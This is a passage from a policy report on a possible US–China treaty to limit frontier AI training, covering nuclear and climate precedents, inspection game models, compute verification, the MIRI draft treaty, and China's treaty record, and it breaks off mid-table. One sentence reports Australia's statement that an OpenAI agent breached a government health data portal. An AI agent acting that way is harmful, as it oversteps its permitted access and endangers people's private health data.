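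The three arrangements spread in different ways. The hotline stayed bilateral, and France and Britain set up their own lines to Moscow in the 1960s. The three nuclear powers that negotiated the test ban opened it to all other countries, which could accept the text or stay out. Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in 1967, and other countries then won changes, including a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

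The last method would suit AI best if the United States and China ever agreed on a limit. They could settle the hardest questions between themselves, but other countries would have some influence before signing. China has reason to care about that influence. In 1963 it called the test ban a fraud meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and it exploded its first bomb a year later. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. India or France could react to a US–Chinese AI treaty much as China did to the test ban.

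The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) is a better precedent for the incident channel. It requires each party to warn countries that a radioactive release might affect. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl disaster that April and had it ready for signature by September, and it took effect in October. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all joined. An AI version would help countries that a US–China channel leaves out. One of them is Australia, which said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

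The nuclear comparison is weakest for a limit on frontier AI. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the 1963 test ban, each could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory, for example by collecting radioactive dust. The negotiators left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on inspections. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air, so even a partial limit would have to be checked some other way.

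Governments also owned the bombs and could stop testing them in the atmosphere themselves, whereas most frontier AI belongs to companies, so governments would need domestic laws to make them comply. The superpowers gave up relatively little under the test ban, since they continued testing underground. A similar bargain on AI would be easiest for Washington and Beijing if it stopped something dangerous that neither needed for its main work, such as testing agents on systems connected to the public internet.

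## When joining pays: incentives and inspection

The United States and China might both be better off if neither trained more dangerous AI, but still fail to agree, because each could gain by breaking a limit that the other kept. Inspection can remove that temptation. How good the inspection has to be depends on what each government thinks it would gain by cheating.

### A model of two rivals

Suppose the two countries agree to stop training AI systems above a certain size. Each government then either restrains its developers or lets them race. The numbers below are invented and show only how strongly a government prefers one result to another.

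| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 for each | 0 for the United States, 4 for China |
| **United States races** | 4 for the United States, 0 for China | 1 for each |

If China restrains its developers, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining its own. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining its developers. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both restrained their developers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

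Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheating country with probability *d*, and that both countries race if they do. A country that cheats gets 4 if it escapes notice and 1 if it is caught, for an average of 4 − 3*d*. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when *d* is at least 1/3, so inspectors would need to catch only one violation in three.

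Inspectors would have to detect cheating much more reliably if the gain from racing alone were larger. A government that expects the first country with superhuman AI to dominate all others might value racing alone at 10. Cheating then yields 10 − 9*d*, and compliance is the better choice only when *d* is at least 7/9, or about 78%.

A government that fears losing control of its own systems might instead value racing alone at 2. It would then prefer to restrain its developers if its rival did too, but restraining alone would still leave it with 0. If it thinks the rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when *p* is 1/2 or more. Neither country wants to cheat in this version, but each needs some confidence that the other will show restraint too. Inspection would mostly serve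 to provide that confidence.

The threat to resume racing is believable in all three versions, because a country that finds itself restraining alone does better by racing too.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that inspectors catch a cheating country before it gains anything. If they catch it late and it keeps a lead worth 2, cheating yields 4 − 2*d*, and *d* must be at least 1/2 to deter it. Inspectors may also accuse an innocent country. If they do so one time in ten and both countries then race, keeping the agreement is worth only 2.8, and *d* must be at least 0.4 even when inspectors catch cheating early.

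It also treats the two countries as equals. If American officials expect to win an open race, they may value the race at more than 3, and then no inspection system could make the limit attractive to them. China worries that a limit on new training would leave American companies with the better existing models.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. They could still make a deal, but the inspections would have to be good enough to deter the government that sees more to gain from racing.

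Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that vague dangers motivate people poorly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes research in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a catastrophe without knowing exactly how much was enough. They did not play safe by contributing the most that might be needed. The study suggests that people may need to know the danger point to within 10 to 30% before fear of crossing it makes them cooperate. Nobody knows the danger point for AI anywhere near that precisely.

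Finally, more than two countries can build advanced AI. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett used two mathematical models to study treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so members keep them only if it is in their interest. He found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. This is less discouraging for frontier AI than for the climate, because two countries have most of the leading developers. The finding would become more relevant to AI if dozens of countries could afford the training.

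### Why one environmental treaty worked and another did not

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must at once attract the countries that matter, keep them from cheating, and require a substantial change in what they do. Negotiators can easily achieve one or two of these. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and complied with it perfectly, since it did not require them to cut emissions. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations on AI likewise require no substantial change in what countries do.

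The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required some rich countries to cut their emissions. The United States stayed out, and China and India joined only because they did not have to cut anything. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus another 30% of it, in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next target, so it could insist on one generous enough to offset the penalty.

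Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against it. Shortly before an American election year, the EU prepared to retaliate with tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU had to act. The EU did not need American consent to carry out the punishment, whereas a country punished under Kyoto could in effect withhold its consent.

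The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success. It phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It set limits for both rich and poor countries but gave poor ones more time. Its negotiators also used three methods that an AI treaty could copy.

**Entry into force.** The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven members, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled, had ratified it, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. An AI treaty could similarly name the United States and China as countries that must ratify before it takes effect. The treaty would then bind neither country until both had ratified, so neither would risk having to restrain itself alone under it. This might be enough to bring both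 in if they fear the technology, so that racing alone is worth only 2. If racing alone is worth 4, both might join and then cheat. Barrett found that Kyoto's condition for entry into force did little to change how countries behaved. Such a clause also lets each named country block the treaty, as happened with the nuclear test ban.

**Trade measures.** The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading with outsiders in the banned chemicals or products that contain them. According to Barrett, members never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough. Countries believed the threat because members already wanted to keep production from moving to outsiders, and a ban would help them do that. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member also shrank the market left to outsiders, until staying out made little sense.

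A trade penalty worth 2 would cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a game in which each country does best by joining if it expects the other to join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that this is the best that linking trade to another problem can achieve. Both countries could still end up racing if each expected the other to stay out.

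Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders or to buy AI services from them. This could work well on the Gulf states, which depend on American chips. It would work less well on China, because the United States already withholds its best chips from China. Washington could offer to relax the controls if China joined, but American officials say the controls are not negotiable. Barrett also warns that threats usually become less believable the more severe they are, and that countries may respond to penalties they consider unfair with a trade war.

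**Benefits for members.** Since 1990 rich countries have paid poorer members' costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. Inside Climate News reports that the money mattered to countries such as India, which had planned to make more CFCs and at first resisted joining. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar idea for the climate from the economist William Nordhaus, in which members give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get. For AI the benefits could be chips, computing power or access to the best permitted models.

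Membership benefits do more to attract countries than to keep them honest. If membership is worth an extra 1, an honest member gets 4, as much as it could get by racing outside the treaty. But a member that cheats secretly also gets the benefit until inspectors catch it, so cheating yields 5 − 4*d*, and *d* must still be at least 1/4 for honesty to do as well as cheating.

The negotiators in Montreal were also lucky that the damage threatened every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell them. Frontier AI companies have no safe substitute to sell. Some economists argue that environmental treaties only record what countries would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by comparing expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation, and concluded that the Montreal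 Protocol had made a real difference.

### What inspectors would have to find

A limit on training has to be set on a quantity that inspectors can measure before a model exists, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The usual proposal is to count the arithmetic operations that go into training. This count is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the training time.

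An advanced AI chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ (400 trillion) useful operations a second during training, so a thousand of them take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. That total is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | About 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 3 days |
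| 100,000 | About 7 hours |

Companies with the largest data centres could therefore break such a limit within a day. Monthly inspections would miss the breach, so inspectors would have to monitor large sites continuously.

To know where to look, inspectors would first need governments to declare their data centres. They would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, because a government could otherwise fill a secret building with chips that nobody had counted. At declared sites, they would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Finally, they would need the right to visit undeclared sites that another government suspected.

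Inspection costs money and reduces secrecy, which affects who joins. The economist McEvoy has modelled environmental treaties in which members must pay for enforcement. In the model, this expense makes fewer treaties worthwhile, but those that countries do make have more members. Both effects are stronger when monitoring is inaccurate.

### A complete draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most complete drafts of an AI treaty. Four people wrote the draft, all staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The treaty's fifteen articles would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing AI.

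The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. They could add other members later. A technical body would carry out the inspections. In an emergency, it could change the limits within days, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
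| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared, monitored site |

These limits are very strict. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek that used about three times as many. Even the American chip rule of November 2026 would let a Chinese company rent about 750 H100s without a licence, enough to reach the MIRI limit in under six weeks.

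The draft's limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to spare hobbyists while slowing secret training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, assuming faster, less precise arithmetic than the table above does.

Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips and put them in declared sites. They would update their lists every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. For a medium-sized training run, a company would have to hand over its code, open its data to supervised inspection and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. An American start-up could therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval to train a model far smaller than today's best.

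A limit on computing power would not be enough on its own, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years 37 chips could do what once took a thousand. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked.

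Countries could leave with twelve months' notice, but they would first have to give up or disable their large groups of chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the treaty, the last resort would be sabotage or a military strike on its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

The threat to bomb data centres is hard to believe between nuclear powers. The United States would be very unlikely to bomb one in China over a training run, and China would know it. Barrett's warning about severe punishments applies here. The threat would be more credible against a smaller country, but it might also discourage that country from joining.

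Under the draft, an inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so Washington and Beijing could each block inspections of their own territory. The draft does not specify which countries must ratify it before it takes effect. It is meant as an illustration, and governments are expected to negotiate the details.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger justifies such a treaty, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller will find the treaty too burdensome. They admit that the United States would give up its lead, that the treaty would impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. Scher and colleagues therefore also outline a gradual path, in which the two governments would begin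 with a joint declaration and secure communication lines, then tell each other about large training runs in advance, and test inspection methods before accepting any limits. The incident channel of September 2026 would be an early step on that path.

### Which checks work now

Some of the necessary methods already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates many methods by feasibility and how soon they could be ready. The table combines some of its ratings with those of Scher and colleagues.

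| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power records and other intelligence | Where large data centres are | Works for 100,000 chips and probably for 10,000; uncertain for 1,000 |
| Joint monitoring of fences and gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Highly feasible, in under two years |
| Cameras inside data centres | Whether anyone removes or alters chips | Already standard, but inspectors would need access or their own cameras |
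| Tracking chip production | Where new chips go | Feasible, because few companies make the key parts |
| Slow cables between chips | That chips can run models but hardly train them | Works with the training methods of 2025 |
| Controls built into chips | What a chip is doing, from a distance | Two to five years for versions that could resist a capable government |
| Monitoring the use of finished models | Whether a model is doing dangerous work | Unclear |

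Gate monitoring has a good precedent. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile plants for thirteen years, and weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles big enough to carry a missile. They could not go inside the plants. Gate monitoring at a data centre would catch someone bringing in extra chips, but not a company that used its declared chips for a banned training run.

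To detect such a run, inspectors could compare a company's records with the site's power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Data centres that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones, make some of these checks harder.

Chip tracking currently depends on a few companies, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But China is building its own supply chain, so tracking would increasingly depend on access to Chinese factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which cannot easily join a treaty alongside China, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear sites.

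Models that are already trained may become the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues could largely set them aside because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research on their own. If newer models can, a country could obey every limit on training and still make rapid progress by having existing models look for better methods. A treaty would then have to cover how companies use their models, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

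The methods that work now are best at finding large data centres and watching what goes in and out. They could probably meet the one-in-three standard for a huge secret project, but probably not the 78% standard for a smaller project or for banned work inside a declared site.

### What chemical weapons inspections suggest

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closest existing model, because it also covers private companies whose products are mostly harmless. Members must declare certain plants and chemicals, and international inspectors visit both military and commercial sites. According to Scher and colleagues, members have declared 97 former weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

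Inspections need not reveal trade secrets. The convention's rules let a company cover sensitive equipment or limit access to certain rooms, as long as it answers the inspectors' questions another way. A data centre could similarly show how many operations its chips had performed without revealing the model.

A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within twelve hours. No single country can block it, whereas the United States or China could block an inspection under the MIRI draft. But no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources or provoking a demand in return, so a right to inspect may deter less than it appears to.

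The United States accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention with exceptions. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for testing. An AI treaty would probably attract similar exceptions, and China could copy them.

Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for than AI training in one respect, because a laboratory can find traces of a nerve agent weeks later. A training run leaves records, which its owner can delete, and a model, which is easy to hide because it fits on a few storage drives. Even with chemicals, inspection has not always stopped cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but international investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

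### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Both governments would object to foreign inspectors in their data centres, partly because a spy among them could copy an entire frontier model, which can be worth billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues propose barring inspectors from taking data or storage devices off site and letting the inspected country approve the team's members. Monitoring from outside the building would reveal even less secret information, but it would also provide weaker evidence of compliance. Neither side can have both complete secrecy and complete assurance, so negotiators would have to decide how much of each to give up.

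Military and intelligence sites would be even harder to inspect. The draft allows lighter checks there, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors, but a country that wanted to cheat would hide its project at such a site.

American officials would probably also object that inspection means the "globalist regulation" that Trump rejected in Shenzhen. Using only American and Chinese inspectors, with no role for the UN, would partly meet this objection. A ban on research would also raise a free speech problem under the US Constitution. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the government had that power.

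Better inspection cannot answer the objection that a treaty would make the United States lose its lead, because that objection is to the limit the treaty sets. The objection is less persuasive to officials who think the race itself could end in disaster.

Chinese officials could cite their secrecy laws, but military risk would be a stronger argument. A full list of data centres would also be a list of targets, and Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips are easier to disable when they are in a few known places. One reply is that satellites can already find the largest sites in both countries, so a list would reveal mainly the smaller ones. Negotiators could leave the smaller sites out at first, but the agreement would then miss smaller projects.

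China would also have good reason to call the MIRI draft unfair. The draft would ban research on better AI chips and require the Council, including Washington, to approve each transfer of chipmaking machines, so China would remain behind in the industry where it most wants to catch up. A treaty that let both countries build up to the same ceiling would be fairer, but American officials would have to accept Chinese progress that their export controls are meant to prevent.

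A less ambitious agreement would avoid most of these objections. The two governments could tell each other about large training runs in advance and let inspectors count chips at a few commercial sites, but no military ones. This would show whether inspectors from one country can work in the other's data centres and give each side some evidence about whether the other means to comply, though it would not catch a secret project.

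### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, has asked more than one question about a treaty, and the questions differ in what the two countries must have done for the answer to be yes.

| Question | Estimates from | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will both be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development"? | August 2025 | 17% | 26% | 36% |
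| Will both have signed such a treaty? | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |

The two rows come from the Metaculus questions *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, respectively. Some of the gap between them makes sense, because the United States often signs treaties that it never ratifies. But the estimates for signing are about twice as high in every column, and only 19 people contributed to them, so a few optimists could explain much of the difference. On a third Metaculus question, about a "US-China AI Treaty", 11 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and it resolved as "No".

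The phrase "controls or monitors" is also broad. A treaty that only required the two governments to report large training runs might count, while a political declaration would not. Because a binding limit on training is only one of the outcomes that would qualify, the forecasters behind the first row should put its probability by 2030 below 17%.

All these estimates predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the US–China dialogue of September 2026, which may have raised the chances of a treaty. They also predate Trump's speech in Shenzhen, which may have lowered those chances again.

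## What China's participation would show

China's joining an agreement on dangerous AI might show that it intends to restrain its developers, lead it to do things it would not otherwise have done, or change what other governments are willing to accept. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because an agreement can have one of these effects without the others. For example, if China joined a treaty that only repeated its domestic rules, little would change inside China, but American politicians could no longer say that China had refused to sign.

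### What joining reveals about intentions

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe whether it plans to keep an agreement. Other governments have to infer this from what China does, and an action is evidence that China plans to comply only if a state that planned to cheat would be less likely to take it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a credible signal has to harm a dishonest sender, though not necessarily an honest one.

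Suppose observers think there is a 30% chance that a state means to comply with limits on AI. Out of 1,000 such states, 300 would mean to comply and 700 would not. A state that means to comply has a 90% chance of joining any agreement. One that does not has an 80% chance of endorsing a text that requires nothing of it, but only a 10% chance of accepting a treaty with inspections. These numbers are invented, like the payoffs in the model of two rivals.

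| | Costless text | Treaty with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| States that mean to comply and join | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| States that do not mean to comply but join | 560 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| Chance that a state that joins means to comply | 270 of 830, about 33% | 270 of 340, about 79% |
| Chance that a state that refuses means to comply | 30 of 170, about 18% | 30 of 660, about 5% |

Endorsing the text that imposes no burden raises the estimate only from 30% to about 33%, because most of the states that plan to cheat also endorse it. Joining the treaty with inspections raises the estimate to about 79%.

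The Bletchley Declaration required almost nothing of its signatories. It set no limit on developers, so even a government that did not intend to restrain them had little reason to refuse. China later endorsed the Paris and New Delhi declarations too. Even if the three endorsements counted as independent evidence, the estimate would reach only about 38%. They are not independent, because a government that endorses one undemanding text will probably endorse the next.

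The table also suggests that a government's refusal to endorse an undemanding text is more informative than an endorsement. But a government can refuse because of the politics around the text, as China may have done in Seoul and the United States in Paris.

The result for the inspected treaty depends heavily on the quality of the inspections. A state that thought it could hide a project might join with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the estimate of its sincerity after it joined would then be only 49%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. An American official who began with a 10% estimate of Chinese sincerity would reach 50% after China joined the inspected treaty, while a colleague who began at 30% would reach 79%, so the two could still disagree about what to do next.

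Yoder gives several reasons why a sincere China would find it hard to reassure others. One is that a rising state gains from cooperating while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because cooperation keeps stronger states from opposing it. In the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have behaved the same way. Similarly, a China that is short of chips could accept a ceiling on AI training now and abandon it once its chip industry catches up.

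A shared ceiling would also hold back American companies more than Chinese ones at first, so even a Chinese government that planned to cheat later would have a reason to join. Yoder similarly argues that signing an arms control agreement shows a state's good intentions only if the agreement favours the other side.

Sincere governments may also stay out, since inspections would expose their commercial secrets and military sites. If a state that meant to comply had only a 40% chance of joining the inspected treaty, a refusal would lower the estimated probability that a state means to comply from 30% to 22%, not to 5%. A Chinese refusal to admit foreign inspectors would then be fairly weak evidence of bad faith.

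Other governments would also have to guess why China had joined. It might want chips, better standing among developing countries, or protection from an AI that nobody can control. Yoder thinks a state reveals more by helping to build and pay for institutions the other side wants than by merely joining them. By that standard, Washington can learn little from WAICO, because China designed it to suit its own aims.

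CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways a government can make a promise about AI costly. The steps in the last column adapt its examples to China.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | What China could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Promise publicly to test every frontier model |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens later | Build large testing facilities and make developers register their models |
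| Instalment cost | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Let inspectors account for the AI chips in its data centres |
| Reducible cost | At the start, though it can recover some of the cost | Invest in models whose workings people can understand |

Instalment costs, such as repeated inspections, are probably the most useful signal here, since each inspection gives other governments fresh evidence. A public promise would be less useful because the Communist Party controls the Chinese press and Chinese citizens have few ways to punish leaders who break their word to foreigners.

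Public promises may not bind a democracy much better than they bind China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain.

Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties. AI could make a country so powerful that penalties which look severe today would no longer deter it. Its intentions may also change, either because new people take office or because dominance becomes achievable. They wrote about the United States, but both difficulties also apply to China. A treaty signed by Xi reveals little about his successor's intentions, and Beijing likewise has to estimate what future American presidents will do, knowing how often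 past ones have left agreements.

### Whether treaties change what states do

If China complied with an AI treaty, that alone would not prove that the treaty had changed anything, because states tend to join treaties they already intend to keep. Political scientists have debated this problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports.

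In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the legal commitment caused this or the countries that signed were already different. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug.

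The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Von Stein found that among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% in the years just before signing. The Fund also usually waited until countries had removed most restrictions before urging them to accept the article. She used a statistical model to account for reasons to sign that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She estimated the treaty's effect at 13 points, about half of Simmons's estimate, and concluded that the commitment itself had little power to constrain countries.

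Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing governments and also constrain them. A government may remove restrictions early because it wants to join, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the change. After joining, it may face a temptation it did not foresee and resist for longer because its reputation is at stake.

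Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. When they kept everything else in von Stein's model the same, correcting for selection reduced the estimated effect only from about 16 points to 13. Most of the remaining gap between the two studies' estimates came from other choices, mainly how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins then compared countries that had signed with similar countries that had not, and found effects close to the original estimate.

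This exchange suggests looking at what China does before it ratifies a treaty. If Beijing made its AI developers report serious incidents so that it could join, the treaty would have changed China's behavior before China ratified it. But payment rules are an easier case than AI, because the Fund can easily see whether a country restricts payments, and no country gains a military advantage by doing so.

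*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on many kinds of multilateral treaties. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The statistical analysis combined results from the 82 higher-quality studies.

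The team found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that researchers had linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. It suggests that repressive governments may gain diplomatic credit by signing such treaties and face few consequences for ignoring them. Critics of an AI treaty could raise the same worry about China.

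Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expelling a member. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no similar benefit, which counts against the expectation that inspections would make an AI treaty work. One reply is that oversight in many treaties means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is much weaker than inspectors counting chips. Another is that inspections deter cheating only if getting caught has consequences. In the model of two rivals, the consequence is that both countries go back to racing.

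The team announced some of its comparisons in advance in its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. The team planned to compare treaties by policy area, enforcement and number of members, so it probably did not choose these comparisons because they gave striking results. But averages hide differences between treaties. Swanson and Mason found, for example, that the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, had made a real difference. A treaty can also seem ineffective because there are too few good studies of it. An agreement between only the United States and China would fall outside the review.

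Hoffman and colleagues also found larger effects in studies that measured change from the time of signing than in those that measured it from ratification or entry into force. Negotiating and announcing a treaty may therefore influence governments more than the later legal steps do. If so, even a treaty that China signed but never ratified might affect China's behavior.

### How China has kept its commitments

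**The nuclear test ban** is the clearest case of a treaty China has signed but not ratified. China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, the year it signed. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* notes that China's signature still obliges it not to act against the treaty's purpose. Beijing says it has stopped testing.

In February 2026 the United States for the first time directly accused China of breaking the ban. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports the American claim that China set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, tried to hide it, and was preparing for larger ones. A Chinese spokesman called the accusation groundless and said that Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

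The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. The network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the data could not show what had caused them, and Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Inspectors cannot visit the site unless the treaty enters into force, and both China and the United States are helping to prevent that. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* also reports a 2020 State Department complaint that China had blocked access to data from its seismic sensors.

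Kommersant's *WSJ*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of September 2026, says American officials proposed new radiation and seismic sensors in secret talks with China. China's agreement to the sensors would reveal more about its intentions than its signature has in thirty years.

China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that it can tolerate foreign inspectors in private industry. China ratified the convention in 1997, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. It declared former weapons facilities and has since accepted hundreds of international inspections, including at chemical companies. But in recent years the American government has said it cannot certify that China complies, because of Chinese research on toxins and drugs that might have military uses.

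China also had unusual reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Japan's army abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China during the Second World War, and the convention obliges Japan to destroy them. Chemical weapons probably mattered little to China's defence by the 1990s. Chinese leaders attach far more importance to AI, so they might not accept equally intrusive inspections of it.

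**The South China Sea ruling** shows what China may do when a treaty body decides against it on a subject it considers vital. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The Philippines began arbitration against it under the convention in 2013, and China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea.

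Such rulings are final and binding under the convention, but China called this one null and void. Its legal defence is that the case was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries. The convention does not cover sovereignty over land, and in 2006 China had used its right to exclude disputes over sea boundaries from arbitration. The tribunal disagreed with this description. China would probably also resist an AI treaty that let an outside body decide whether China had broken it, perhaps before signing.

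**The 2015 cyber commitment** was a political promise. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to benefit its companies. The promise is separate from the UN norm on critical infrastructure from the same year. The American security company FireEye counted about 60 intrusions in February 2013 by groups it believed to be Chinese, and fewer than ten in May 2016.

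But the decline had begun in 2014, more than a year before the promise. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking that May and was preparing sanctions before the summit. The promise may therefore have reflected a change already under way, much as von Stein argued about Article VIII. By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials said China was breaking the promise.

A government can fail to comply with a treaty without having planned to cheat, as happened with CFC-11, a chemical used mainly in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop making it by 2010, and their reports indicated that they had. But from about 2013, its concentration in the air fell more slowly than scientists expected. Researchers traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China, as they recount in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to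 eastern China*.

According to NOAA (2021), the US atmospheric agency, eastern China's emissions rose from about 7,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 15,000 in 2014–2017, then fell to about 5,000 in 2019. That fall accounts for roughly 60% of the global decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Scientists could not locate the remaining emissions because too few monitoring stations cover the rest of the world.

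Scientists first announced the global rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, in 2018. The findings led the Chinese government to crack down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. No public evidence shows that Beijing had ordered or approved the production, and manufacturers probably wanted a cheap ingredient. China could similarly sign an AI treaty in good faith and fail to control a company that trained a banned model. Although outsiders could measure CFC-11 in the air, about five years passed between the first extra emissions and the announcement, and an AI developer could train many models in that time.

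Other major powers have mixed records under the same agreements.

| Agreement | What other powers did | Compared with China |
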